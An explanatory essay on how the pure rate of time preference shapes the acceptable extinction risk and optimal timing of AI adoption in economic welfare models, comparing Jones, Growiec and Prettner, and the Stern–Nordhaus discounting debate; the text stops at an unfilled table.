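# How the pure rate of time preference changes the optimal speed of AI adoption

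## The choice these models describe

Several economists have built models in which advanced AI makes people much richer but may also kill everyone. An imagined decision-maker, called the planner, can adopt the technology, delay or slow its adoption, or refuse it for good. The planner chooses the option with the highest expected welfare over the whole future. That total depends on the pure rate of time preference, written ρ (rho), which is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later.

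Testing how sensitive the planner's choice is to ρ means changing ρ while holding everything else fixed, including the growth that AI brings, the danger, the size of the population and the value of a life. Sometimes the choice does not change. When it does, the direction differs between models.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models a simple choice. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, roughly the US rate over the past 150 years. With AI, it grows by 10 percent a year or, in the limiting case of a singularity, immediately becomes infinite. But adopting AI carries a one-time risk, δ, that everyone dies at that moment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2025) also allows for extinction decades or centuries after AI has taken over the important decisions. The third option, adopting AI later or more slowly, is now a practical policy question. *Risk Ceilings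 and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) studies proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which include a temporary pause on improving the strongest models and a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

### What ρ measures

At a constant rate ρ, welfare t years from now has a weight of e^(−ρt) relative to welfare today. After 100 years, that weight is about 5 percent when ρ is 3 percent a year, 37 percent when ρ is 1 percent, and 90 percent when ρ is 0.1 percent. The higher values of ρ come mostly from market behaviour and the lower ones from ethical argument.

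In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes ρ as what remains after accounting for every other reason to discount. Small differences in ρ have large effects over long periods. Ord gives the example that at ρ = 1 percent, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts for a billion years counts as less bad than a single year of the same damage now. The weight at year 500 is e^(−5), or 0.7 percent, and the weights from then on add up to about two thirds of one present year.

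There are two other main reasons, neither of which involves caring less about the future as such. Later people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. They also may not exist, because a catastrophe may have come first.

Official discount rates usually bundle all three. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers the appraisal of public projects, sets a rate of 3.5 percent a year, made up of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for catastrophic risk and 2 percent for rising incomes. Someone who discounts at 3.5 percent may therefore be nearly impartial between generations. The guidance uses ρ for the sum of the first two, 1.5 percent, whereas ρ as Jones and Ord use it is only the 0.5 percent. Health is discounted at 1.5 percent because, according to *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the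 argument from rising incomes does not apply to it.

### Adding up welfare

The planner's total, in its general form, is

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · S(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per person at time t, u is the welfare a person gets from a year at that consumption, N(t) is the number of people, and S(t) is the probability that humanity has survived until t. Of the three reasons for discounting, pure time preference enters through the factor e^(−ρt), possible extinction through S(t), and the lower value of a dollar to richer people through the shape of u.

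Survival depends on the hazard rate, h, the probability of extinction per year given survival so far. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard H leaves a survival probability of e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 per month for twelve months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of surviving the year is then e^(−0.12), or about 89 percent, which leaves an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

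A constant hazard rate h has the same effect on discounting as an equal increase in ρ, because the two add in the exponent. A planner with ρ = 0 who expects a permanent 1 percent yearly chance of extinction gives the future the same weight as a planner with ρ = 1 percent who expects no extinction risk. A technology can change h but not ρ, because ρ reflects the planner's values.

The factor N(t) makes this a sum over everyone alive, so a future with twice as many equally happy people counts twice as much. Growiec and Prettner call this the Benthamite case and contrast it with a Millian one, in which only average welfare matters and N(t) drops out. If the population grows at a constant rate, switching between the two cases is equivalent to changing the discount rate, so their calculations can be used for both.

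### Why utility may have a ceiling

Nearly all of these papers take u from one family of functions, with constant relative risk aversion. Jones writes it as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The parameter γ, the curvature of utility, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer (Growiec and Prettner write it θ). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

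The constant ū would make no difference in most of economics, but it matters a great deal here because these models compare living with not living and set the welfare of the dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative at every level of consumption, so without a positive ū, life would always be worse than death. The term approaches zero as consumption rises, so utility u is bounded, rising toward ū but never exceeding it. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound.

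Setting ū requires knowing how good present life is compared with being dead. Jones measures this with v, the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Formally, v = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), where dividing the welfare of a year by the marginal utility u′(c) converts it into consumption, which is then divided by c. The evidence for v comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the figure Jones uses. Spread over the 40 remaining years of a 40-year-old, that is $250,000 per life-year. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 in Jones's calibration, so v is about 6.

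That is a round number, not a measurement. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $13.2 million for 2023, when Jones's working paper came out, and is now $14.2 million. With the same 40 years and $40,000 in consumption, the 2023 figure would put v a little above 8. A higher consumption figure would lower v.

With v = 6 and today's consumption set to 1, the constant ū is 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. The welfare of a year of life is then as follows.

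| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| infinite | no limit | 7.0 | 6.5 |

With γ = 2, doubling consumption adds half the utility that unlimited wealth could add, while extinction removes the full 6. This asymmetry accounts for much of the caution in these models, even before discounting by ρ.

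Growiec and Prettner choose the constant differently. They set utility to zero at subsistence and measure consumption in multiples of that level, which makes the ceiling on utility 1/(γ−1). Their reported results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, a number that looks more like an income in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. That level implies a v of about 11 when γ = 1, about 430 when γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 when γ = 2. Nobody has measured values of life as high as the last two. Their planner refuses risks that Jones's planner would take, and for γ above 1 the choice of constant accounts for most of that difference.

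Growiec and Prettner themselves raise a more general worry about γ. This one parameter has to describe both how much a person dislikes uneven consumption over time and how willing humanity should be to risk extinction. It is far from obvious that we can infer much about the second from the first.

### The effective discount rate, and infinite totals

If the birth rate is b and the mortality rate m, population grows at b − m. Put that into the welfare integral and the weight on a year t ahead becomes e^(−Dt), where

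D = ρ − b + m

The effective discount rate, D, is the rate at which future welfare loses weight after accounting for population change. Mortality affects D only because deaths slow population growth. So an AI that cured diseases would lower D without changing the pure rate of time preference, ρ.

If welfare per person stays constant forever, its total value is 1/D years of present welfare. In Jones's baseline, ρ − b and m are each 1 percent, so D is 2 percent and the future is worth 50 present years. At D = 0.1 percent, it is worth 1,000. If D is zero or negative, the total is infinite whether the planner adopts AI or refuses it, so the planner can't compare the two. Even a one-in-three chance of extinction doesn't change this, because two thirds of an infinite total is still infinite.

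This is an obstacle for anyone who wants to use a very low ρ. If ρ is 0.1 percent and the population grows by 0.5 percent a year forever, D is −0.4 percent. To get an answer, one has to assume that population growth eventually stops or that some background risk of extinction never goes away.

Without a ceiling on utility, the condition can be stricter still. When γ is below 1, D must exceed (1−γ) times the growth rate of consumption. Growiec and Prettner try γ = 0.7 with AI-driven growth of 30 percent a year, which would require a discount rate above 9 percent, but their rates run from 0.2 to 5 percent. At 1 percent, for example, welfare is finite without AI and infinite with it, so their planner adopts AI at any risk short of certain death. This result arises only because the welfare sum diverges, so it doesn't show how much danger is worth accepting.

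### Three answers to follow

The models give three kinds of answer, and ρ can affect each of them.

The acceptable risk, δ*, is the one-time extinction risk at which the planner is indifferent between adopting AI and never adopting it. Extinction is worth zero, so indifference means (1 − δ*) × W(with AI) = W(without AI). If the actual risk is below δ*, the planner adopts AI.

The pace of adoption matters when nobody yet knows how harmful the technology is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose scale can go up but never down. The planner learns about its dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting. Going fast risks locking in a harmful technology, while going slowly delays the benefits. How much the delay matters depends on how impatient the planner is.

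The optimal delay, τ, is how long the planner should wait before adopting AI when waiting makes it safer. In Gan's version, τ depends on how productive safety research is, since waiting longer helps little if the research achieves little. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Under this analogy, waiting means lost lives as well as lost income.

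### When ρ drops out

The pure rate of time preference, ρ, matters only when gains and losses arrive at different times, as Ord shows in a short proof. Let V be the value of the whole future without AI, at any discount rate. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's welfare by the same factor k at every date, and humanity survives its adoption with probability s. Adopting AI is then worth s·k·V and refusing it is worth V, so the two are equal when s = 1/k. This threshold doesn't depend on ρ, because ρ affects only V, which cancels. Nor does it depend on the size of the future population or any later risk of extinction, as long as adopting AI leaves both unchanged.

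If consumption would stay at today's level forever without AI but become infinite at once with it, then for γ = 2 in the table above, AI raises welfare per year from 6 to 7 at every date. So k = 7/6, and the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 1 in 7, or about 14 percent. With a constant population, the future is worth 33 present years at ρ = 3 percent and 1,000 at ρ = 0.1 percent. The acceptable risk is the same in both cases, because being more patient increases the planner's loss from extinction and gain from AI by the same proportion.

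The cancellation fails if consumption would have grown without AI. People a century or two from now would then be close to the ceiling anyway, so AI would mostly benefit the next few generations. The loss from extinction would be spread over the whole future, so how the gain compares with the loss depends on ρ.

As Ord points out, the effect of delay also depends on the pure rate of time preference, ρ. Delaying a permanent gain by ten years reduces its present value by 26 percent if ρ is 3 percent, but by only 1 percent if ρ is 0.1 percent. Any safety gained during those ten years protects everything that comes afterwards.

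## Market-based and near-zero values of the rate

Economists who want evidence for ρ usually start with interest rates, since saving is a choice between consuming now and later. They use the Ramsey rule, a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who thought ρ should be zero.

### Reading ρ off interest rates

Suppose a household gives up one small unit of consumption today and invests it at the real interest rate r. After t years it has e^(rt) units to spend. The unit would have added u′(c(0)) to welfare today. The proceeds add e^(rt) · u′(c(t)) at time t, and the household multiplies that by e^(−ρt) because it comes later. If the proceeds were worth more than the sacrifice, the household would save more, and if they were worth less, it would save less. A household that is content with its saving therefore has

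u′(c(0)) = e^((r−ρ)t) · u′(c(t))

With constant relative risk aversion, marginal utility is c^(−γ). If consumption grows at a steady rate g, marginal utility at time t is e^(−γgt) times what it is today. The two sides match only if the exponents cancel, which gives

r = ρ + γg

People want to be paid for waiting because they are impatient (ρ) and because they expect to be richer later (γg). The rule r = ρ + γg leaves both ρ and γ unknown, so a modeller who wants to match markets can choose one of them but not both. With r = 5 percent and g = 2 percent, ρ is 3 percent if γ is 1, 1 percent if γ is 2, and minus 1 percent if γ is 3.

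The implied ρ also depends on which interest rate is used. Five percent is a plausible return on business capital, which includes a reward for risk. Safe bonds pay less. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, put the yield on 30-year inflation-linked US bonds at around 3 percent in August 2026. With 2 percent growth, that yield implies a ρ of 1 percent if γ is 1 and minus 1 percent if γ is 2. Accounting for uncertainty about growth changes these values little. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give a version of the rule that subtracts half of γ² times the variance of growth from the interest rate. If growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and γ is 2, this raises the implied ρ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

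Bond yields also move too much to measure a fixed attitude to the future. The same 30-year real yield was below zero for much of 2021, which would put ρ at minus 2 percent or lower even with γ = 1. Explaining the change in yields since then by impatience alone would require Americans to have become three percentage points more impatient in five years, which is implausible.

### How expectations about AI distort the inference

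Investors have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. Chow and colleagues show that both expectations should raise real interest rates. With γ = 1 and a pure rate of time preference ρ of 1 percent, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real interest rate r of 2 percent, and AI-driven growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A constant extinction hazard h adds to ρ.

This biases the estimate of ρ upward. Suppose r is 5 percent and γ is 1, and investors expect growth of 3 percent and an extinction hazard of 0.5 percent a year. Their true ρ is 1.5 percent. A modeller who uses the historical growth rate of 2 percent and ignores extinction will estimate it at 3 percent. If the modeller then uses that estimate in a model of AI risk, the danger from AI is counted twice, once in the survival probability and again in the discount rate.

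Bond yields also cannot show whether investors expect to die or expect a singularity to give them everything they want. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) points out that a bond payment would be worthless to investors in either case, so both prospects have the same effect on the bond's price.

Expected growth may also fail to raise interest rates. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally doesn't lower the value of an extra dollar. The same is true if new products keep giving people something worth buying. In both cases, Chow and colleagues find that expected growth doesn't change r, while expected extinction still raises it. Competition for wealth could also raise rates, independently of growth or extinction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative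 AI Expectations*, models households that compete to build up wealth because it will determine how much automated labour they control. One-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent in the baseline scenarios, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

It is hard to say how large the distortion is in practice. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. Either way, AI had little effect on rates at that time. Their later paper supports the link between real interest rates and growth, finding that in the US, UK, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth.

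Yields have risen a lot since. The 10-year US Treasury yield reached 5.34 percent around the start of October 2026, the highest since 2002, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of that year's rise was in real yields rather than expected inflation. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth, and named inflation and government deficits as the main causes. On that estimate, a one-point rise in yields would inflate the ρ inferred from them by about 0.2 points through AI, and by more through deficits.

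When AI shares fell sharply in early November 2026, long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes this as evidence that public debt, rather than AI, is driving yields. But investors that week were worried about permits and regulation for data centres, so the sell-off is a better test of whether AI companies' borrowing affects yields than of whether beliefs about growth decades away do.

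Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a standard model with γ = 2, this would mean that each release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 points or the yearly chance of extinction or a singularity by about 0.1 points. Neither is a natural response to faster AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, for example that the gains go to wealthy people who save most of them, or that faster growth makes government debt safer, but they can't tell which is right. So theory predicts that AI makes the inferred ρ too high, but the best direct evidence has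 the opposite sign.

### The case for a rate near zero

The argument for a near-zero rate is about what a planner should value, so it doesn't depend on market evidence. Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Henry Sidgwick had already argued on utilitarian grounds in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that when a person lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness. He allowed one exception, for the greater uncertainty about how our actions affect later people and whether those people will exist.

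In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a century later, the injury is no less bad for happening later, just as it would be no less bad for happening far away. He calculated that at a discount rate of 5 percent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He also argued that the usual reasons for discounting, such as uncertainty and the greater wealth of later people, are not reasons to care less about the future as such. Each applies only to some future effects, so a planner should count it only for those, as the AI models do.

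The *Stern Review* (2006), a report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the UK government, applied this position with a rate of 0.1 percent a year. Stern saw no ethical reason for pure time preference except that humanity might not survive, and he chose the rate to allow for that risk. It implies about a 10 percent chance that humanity dies out within a century. Strictly, the pure rate in the Review is zero and the 0.1 percent is a hazard rate. A model of AI adoption that uses this figure shouldn't add the same background risk again.

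### The case against zero

Tjalling Koopmans showed in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) that any ranking of endless streams of consumption must give some preference to earlier consumption if it meets a few reasonable-looking conditions, such as continuity. Treating all generations alike therefore conflicts with other things we want from a ranking, whether or not people are in fact impatient.

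Kenneth Arrow, in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), used an argument from Koopmans to show how much the present generation would have to sacrifice under zero discounting. Suppose that only the present generation can make a certain investment, which pays every later generation a small amount forever. With ρ = 0, the total benefit is infinite however small the payment is, so the planner would have the present generation give up almost everything. Arrow thought that people may give their own interests some extra weight, and that no morality should require such a sacrifice.

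A lower ρ implies a higher saving rate. If capital always earns r, a planner saves a share (r − ρ)/(γr) of income. With ρ = 0, that share is 1/γ, which is all of income if γ is 1, two thirds if γ is 1.5, and half if γ is 2. The economist Partha Dasgupta made this point against Stern in *The Stern Review's Economics of Climate Change* (2007). With a 4 percent return and Stern's values of ρ = 0.1 percent and γ = 1, the planner would save 97.5 percent of income, compared with 25 percent if ρ were 3 percent.

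These numbers depend heavily on the return never falling. In the usual growth model, each extra machine adds less than the last one, and later people are richer largely because of technical progress. If capital earns a third of income, 5 percent of it wears out each year and growth is 2 percent, then with γ = 1 the planner saves 33 percent of income at ρ = 0.1 percent and 23 percent at ρ = 3 percent. Saving 33 percent is a real sacrifice but not an absurd one, so the objection is much weaker for today's economy. It becomes strong again in a fully automated economy. In the AI scenario of Growiec and Prettner, machines and software replace human work, so output grows in proportion to capital and the return doesn't fall.

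William Nordhaus, who built DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, made the most influential argument from observed behaviour. He held that the model's discount rate should reproduce observed returns and saving. If capital earns 5 or 6 percent, a society can help its descendants more by investing at that rate than by paying for climate projects that earn 2 percent. Over a century, a dollar grows to about $245 at 5.5 percent and about $7 at 2 percent.

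### Stern against Nordhaus

The Stern Review recommended immediate, deep cuts in emissions. It put the cost of unchecked climate change at 5 to 20 percent of world consumption, now and forever, and the cost of avoiding most of it at about 1 percent of output a year. Nordhaus recommended starting with modest cuts and tightening them over the century. Most of their disagreement came from the numbers they put into the Ramsey rule, and little of it from climate science.

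| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| γ | 1 | 2 |
| Growth of consumption per person, g | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Discount rate, r = ρ + γg | 1.4% | about 5.5% |
| Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | $247 | $4 |
| Carbon price, per tonne of CO2 | about $85 | about $10 |

In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Nordhaus ran DICE with both sets of values and changed nothing else in the model. With his own values, the optimal carbon price for 2015 was about $35 per ton of carbon (the $10 per tonne of CO2 in the table), and emissions fell by 14 percent. With Stern's, the price was about $360 and emissions fell by 53 percent.

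Nordhaus also tested Stern's values on an invented problem, in which a quirk of the climate will cost 0.1 percent of consumption every year, starting in 200 years and lasting forever. He asked how much we should pay today to remove it. With γ = 1, the loss in welfare is 0.001 × e^(−200ρ)/ρ. At ρ = 0.1 percent this is 0.82, equivalent to losing 56 percent of one year's consumption. At ρ = 1.5 percent, it is equivalent to losing only 0.3 percent. Nordhaus thought the first answer absurd. Someone who shares Parfit's view could reply that the damage is very large because it lasts forever, and that the second answer is the one that needs defending.

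Stern replied in *The Economics of Climate Change* (2008) that markets are a poor guide to the question. Interest rates reflect how people now alive plan for themselves and their families. People born in 2150 have no say in them, and few markets price promises that far ahead. Dasgupta accepted Stern's near-zero ρ but objected that γ = 1 gives too little weight to the fact that the people paying are poorer than the people who will benefit.

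In the 2007 review, Nordhaus also tried a combination that matters for the AI models. He kept Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent but raised γ to about 3, so that r again matched the market. The recommended carbon price fell back almost to his original one. Climate damage is mostly lost consumption, so its weight depends on r, and a higher γ can offset a lower ρ.

Matching market returns settles much less about AI than about carbon prices, because the planner discounts the loss from extinction at ρ, adjusted for population, rather than at r. Extinction takes away people's whole lives, and the welfare in a life is no smaller when the person is rich. Nordhaus's two market-matching combinations give a dollar in 100 years about the same weight, but they give a year of life at that date a weight of 22 percent at ρ = 1.5 percent and 90 percent at ρ = 0.1 percent. His argument about investing elsewhere also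 fails for extinction, since no fund can compensate people who will never exist.

### What experts and governments use

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting. The mean answer for ρ was 1.1 percent, the median was 0.5 percent and the most common answer was zero. A minority with high answers, up to 8 percent, pulls the mean up. For γ, the mean was 1.35 and the median was 1. For the total rate that governments should use for long-term projects, the mean was 2.3 percent and the median was 2 percent. About three quarters of the economists were comfortable with a total rate of 2 percent.

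Under the Ramsey rule, the experts' mean values for ρ, γ and growth (1.7 percent) imply a discount rate of 3.4 percent, more than a percentage point above what they recommended. Many of them evidently considered other factors, such as uncertainty about growth or the scarcity of natural goods. Nesje and the same co-authors later put similar questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023). The typical views of both groups supported similar climate policies, although their reasoning differed.

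Governments publish total rates and only sometimes say how much of the total is pure time preference.

| Official guidance | Total rate | Pure-time part |
|---|---|---|
| UK Green Book, standard rate | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| UK test for effects on later generations | 3.0% | 0 |
| US Circular A-4 of 2003, reinstated in 2025 | 3% and 7% | not separated |
| US Circular A-4 of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 2% | not separated |
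| US Environmental Protection Agency, climate damages, 2023 | 2% (central) | 0.2% |

The UK test, which the Treasury introduced in 2008, in effect changes only ρ. Both UK rates apply for the first 30 years and decline after that. In the US, the Biden administration lowered the main rate for judging regulations to 2 percent in 2023, citing lower returns on government bonds. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 rules. Neither change was based on a new argument about impatience. The 2003 rules use 3 percent, based on the return on government bonds, and 7 percent, based on the return on private capital before tax. With γ = 1 and growth of 2 percent, the 3 percent rate would imply a ρ of 1 percent and the 7 percent rate a ρ of 5 percent.

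### The rates in the AI models

Jones sets ρ minus the birth rate at 1 percent and also tries −0.45 percent. If the population is constant, the birth rate equals the mortality rate of 1 percent, so these values correspond to a ρ of 2 and 0.55 percent. Growiec and Prettner use 0.2, 1, 3 and 5 percent and call 3 percent reasonable. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and every person counts, their 3 percent corresponds to a ρ of 4 percent. The last two columns below give the interest rate that each choice implies without AI, assuming growth of 2 percent for Jones and 1.75 percent for Growiec and Prettner.

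| Model | ρ, constant population | Implied r if γ = 1 | Implied r if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, low discounting | 0.55% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| Jones, baseline | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 3% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 5% | 6.8% | 8.5% |

The top of the range comes from standard practice. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, note that models of the whole economy typically use about 5 percent, while experiments with individuals give an average of about 33 percent. At 33 percent, welfare ten years away would count for about 6 percent of welfare now, and nobody proposes that rate for a planner. Growiec and Prettner also acknowledge that ρ may include people's fear of extinction. If that fear accounts for part of the 3 or 5 percent, their calculations count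 some of the danger twice.

Both models vary γ while holding ρ fixed, which changes the implied interest rate. Someone who thinks the planner should match markets therefore has to compare results in which both parameters differ, such as ρ = 3 percent with γ = 1 and ρ = 1 percent with γ = 2, which both imply a rate between 4.5 and 5 percent. A reader who sets ρ on ethical grounds can keep it at 0.2 percent and let γ vary.

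## How much one-time extinction risk is acceptable at each rate

In the simplest of these models, the planner accepts the same extinction risk at every value of ρ. In models where growth takes time, the acceptable risk changes with ρ, and whether a higher ρ raises or lowers it depends mainly on the curvature of utility.

### When everything happens at once

Jones begins with a planner who can run a powerful AI for T years and then switch it off. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g, here 10 percent, and carries a hazard h that everyone dies. The model compresses all T years into a single instant. Humanity either dies at once or survives, and survivors consume c = e^(gT) forever, where today's consumption is 1. With a constant population of N people, expected welfare is

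W(T) = e^(−hT) · (N/ρ) · u(c)

One more year of use adds g·u′(c)·c to each survivor's yearly utility and brings a chance h of losing u(c). The factor N/ρ multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels. Dividing what is left by u′(c)·c gives the stopping rule

v(c) = g/h

The planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth g/h years of consumption. According to a summary of Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, neither the discount rate nor population size affects this stopping point. The discount rate cancels out, as in Ord's proof, because running the AI for longer multiplies welfare by the same factor in every future year.

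If h is 1 percent a year, g/h is 10, and v has to rise from 6 to 10. With log utility (γ = 1), v rises one-for-one with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years at 10 percent growth a year, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent above today's, after 4.5 years and at a 4 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a 2 percent risk.

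If h is 2 percent, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever γ is. The threshold is a hazard of 1.67 percent a year. In this model, the answer doesn't depend on ρ but is very sensitive to h, which nobody knows. Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up".

The cancellation depends on consumption staying constant after the AI is switched off. If consumption instead grows by 2 percent a year from then on, as it would have without the AI, a planner with log utility and h = 1 percent runs the AI for 40 − 0.2/ρ years. That is 36 years at ρ = 5 percent, 30 years at 2 percent, 20 years at 1 percent, and none at all at 0.5 percent or less. With γ = 2, the planner doesn't use the AI unless ρ is above 3.5 percent. Later growth means there is more to lose from extinction, especially for a patient planner, while the gain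 from AI is still a single jump in consumption.

### When growth takes time

In Jones's second model, the planner either adopts AI for good, at the one-time risk δ, or never adopts it. Consumption grows at g_AI = 10 percent a year with AI and at g₀ = 2 percent without it. Setting the expected welfare of the two options equal gives the acceptable risk

δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI)

With γ = 2 and v = 6, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c. If consumption grows at rate g, this becomes 7 − e^(−gt) in year t. Adding up all future years at the effective discount rate D gives, per person alive today,

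U = 7/D − 1/(D + g)

The first term is the value of living at the utility ceiling from now on. The second is what people lose because they take time to approach it. Putting in 2 and 10 percent for g and simplifying gives

δ* = 0.08·D / ((D + 0.02) · (6D + 0.7))

The table splits this into two parts: the gain from AI if all goes well, and the value of the future that adoption puts at risk. Both are measured in years of life at today's standard of living. With a constant population, D equals ρ.

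| D | Gain from AI (life-years) | Future with AI (life-years) | Acceptable risk δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.29 | 1,165 | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 5.08 | 232 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 4.04 | 115 | 3.5% |
| 2% | 2.78 | 57 | 4.9% |
| 5% | 1.27 | 22.2 | 5.7% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 10.8 | 5.1% |

When D falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the future becomes about 20 times as valuable, but the gain from AI little more than doubles. The gain is limited because people would eventually have become rich without AI. AI adds about 0.53 units in year 20 to a yearly utility that cannot exceed 7, but 0.14 in year 100 and 0.02 in year 200. Even with no discounting, the extra consumption is worth 6.7 years of present life per person, while the loss from extinction grows without limit as D falls. The acceptable risk therefore goes to zero along with D, and at very low rates it is roughly 5.7 times D.

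The acceptable risk also falls at very high rates. Faster growth brings almost nothing in the first year, and its benefit is greatest about 20 years after adoption. A planner with D = 10 percent gives that year a weight of only 14 percent, whereas extinction takes away a full year of life immediately. The acceptable risk is therefore highest at an intermediate rate, D = 4.8 percent, but it stays between 4.9 and 5.7 percent from D = 2 percent to D = 10 percent. Two planners who set ρ at 2 and 5 percent would disagree about adopting AI only if the extinction risk were between 4.9 and 5.7 percent. Lowering ρ from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, however, cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of nine.

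This result depends on growth without AI. With g₀ = 0 and γ = 2, the acceptable risk rises slightly as the planner becomes more patient, from 12.2 percent at D = 2 percent to 14.2 percent at D = 0.1 percent. So bounded utility makes a patient planner cautious only if people would approach the utility ceiling even without AI.

The acceptable risk also depends on the value of a life-year, v. Setting v to 8, close to what the US Department of Transportation's 2023 figure implies, would lower the acceptable risk in the baseline from 4.9 to 3.8 percent.

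### A singularity

Infinite consumption brings everyone to the utility ceiling at once. For γ above 1, and if AI does not change how long people live, Jones derives

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) · D/(D + (γ−1)g₀)

With γ = 2 and v = 6, the first factor is 1/7, which is the acceptable risk at any discount rate if the world would otherwise stagnate. The second factor corrects for growth without AI, and it shrinks as D falls. The acceptable risk is 11.9 percent at D = 10 percent, 7.1 percent at 2 percent, 4.8 percent at 1 percent and 0.7 percent at 0.1 percent. It never falls as D rises, because the benefits are largest on the first day and an impatient planner doesn't have to wait for them.

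Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity". For γ = 2, this is nearly true for a patient planner, who would accept a 0.5 percent risk for the growth and a 0.7 percent risk for the singularity. It is much less true for an impatient planner with D = 10 percent, for whom the singularity justifies more than twice as much risk as the growth does, because its benefits don't take decades to arrive.

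When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

### Log utility reverses the direction

With log utility and steady growth, utility in year t is v + gt. Discounting it at D gives

U = v/D + g/D²

and the acceptable risk becomes

δ* = (g_AI − g₀)/(vD + g_AI)

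The discount rate D now appears only in the denominator, so lowering it always raises the acceptable risk. With v = 6 and the same growth rates as before, the acceptable risk is 11 percent at D = 10 percent, 36 percent at 2 percent and 75 percent at 0.1 percent.

The reason is that AI widens the gap in yearly utility by 0.08 units every year, forever. When D is very low, the planner's choice depends mostly on the distant future, when yearly utility is almost five times as high with AI as without it. The planner would then accept a survival probability of one in five, or an extinction risk of 80 percent. By contrast, patience lowered the acceptable risk in the version of the simple model where consumption keeps growing after the AI is switched off, even with log utility, because AI there brought a single jump and no lasting increase in growth.

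One formula covers log utility as well as higher values of γ:

δ* = (g_AI − g₀)·D / ((D + (γ−1)g₀) · (vD + (1 + (γ−1)v)·g_AI))

With 2 percent growth without AI, 10 percent with it and v = 6, it gives the following.

| D | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
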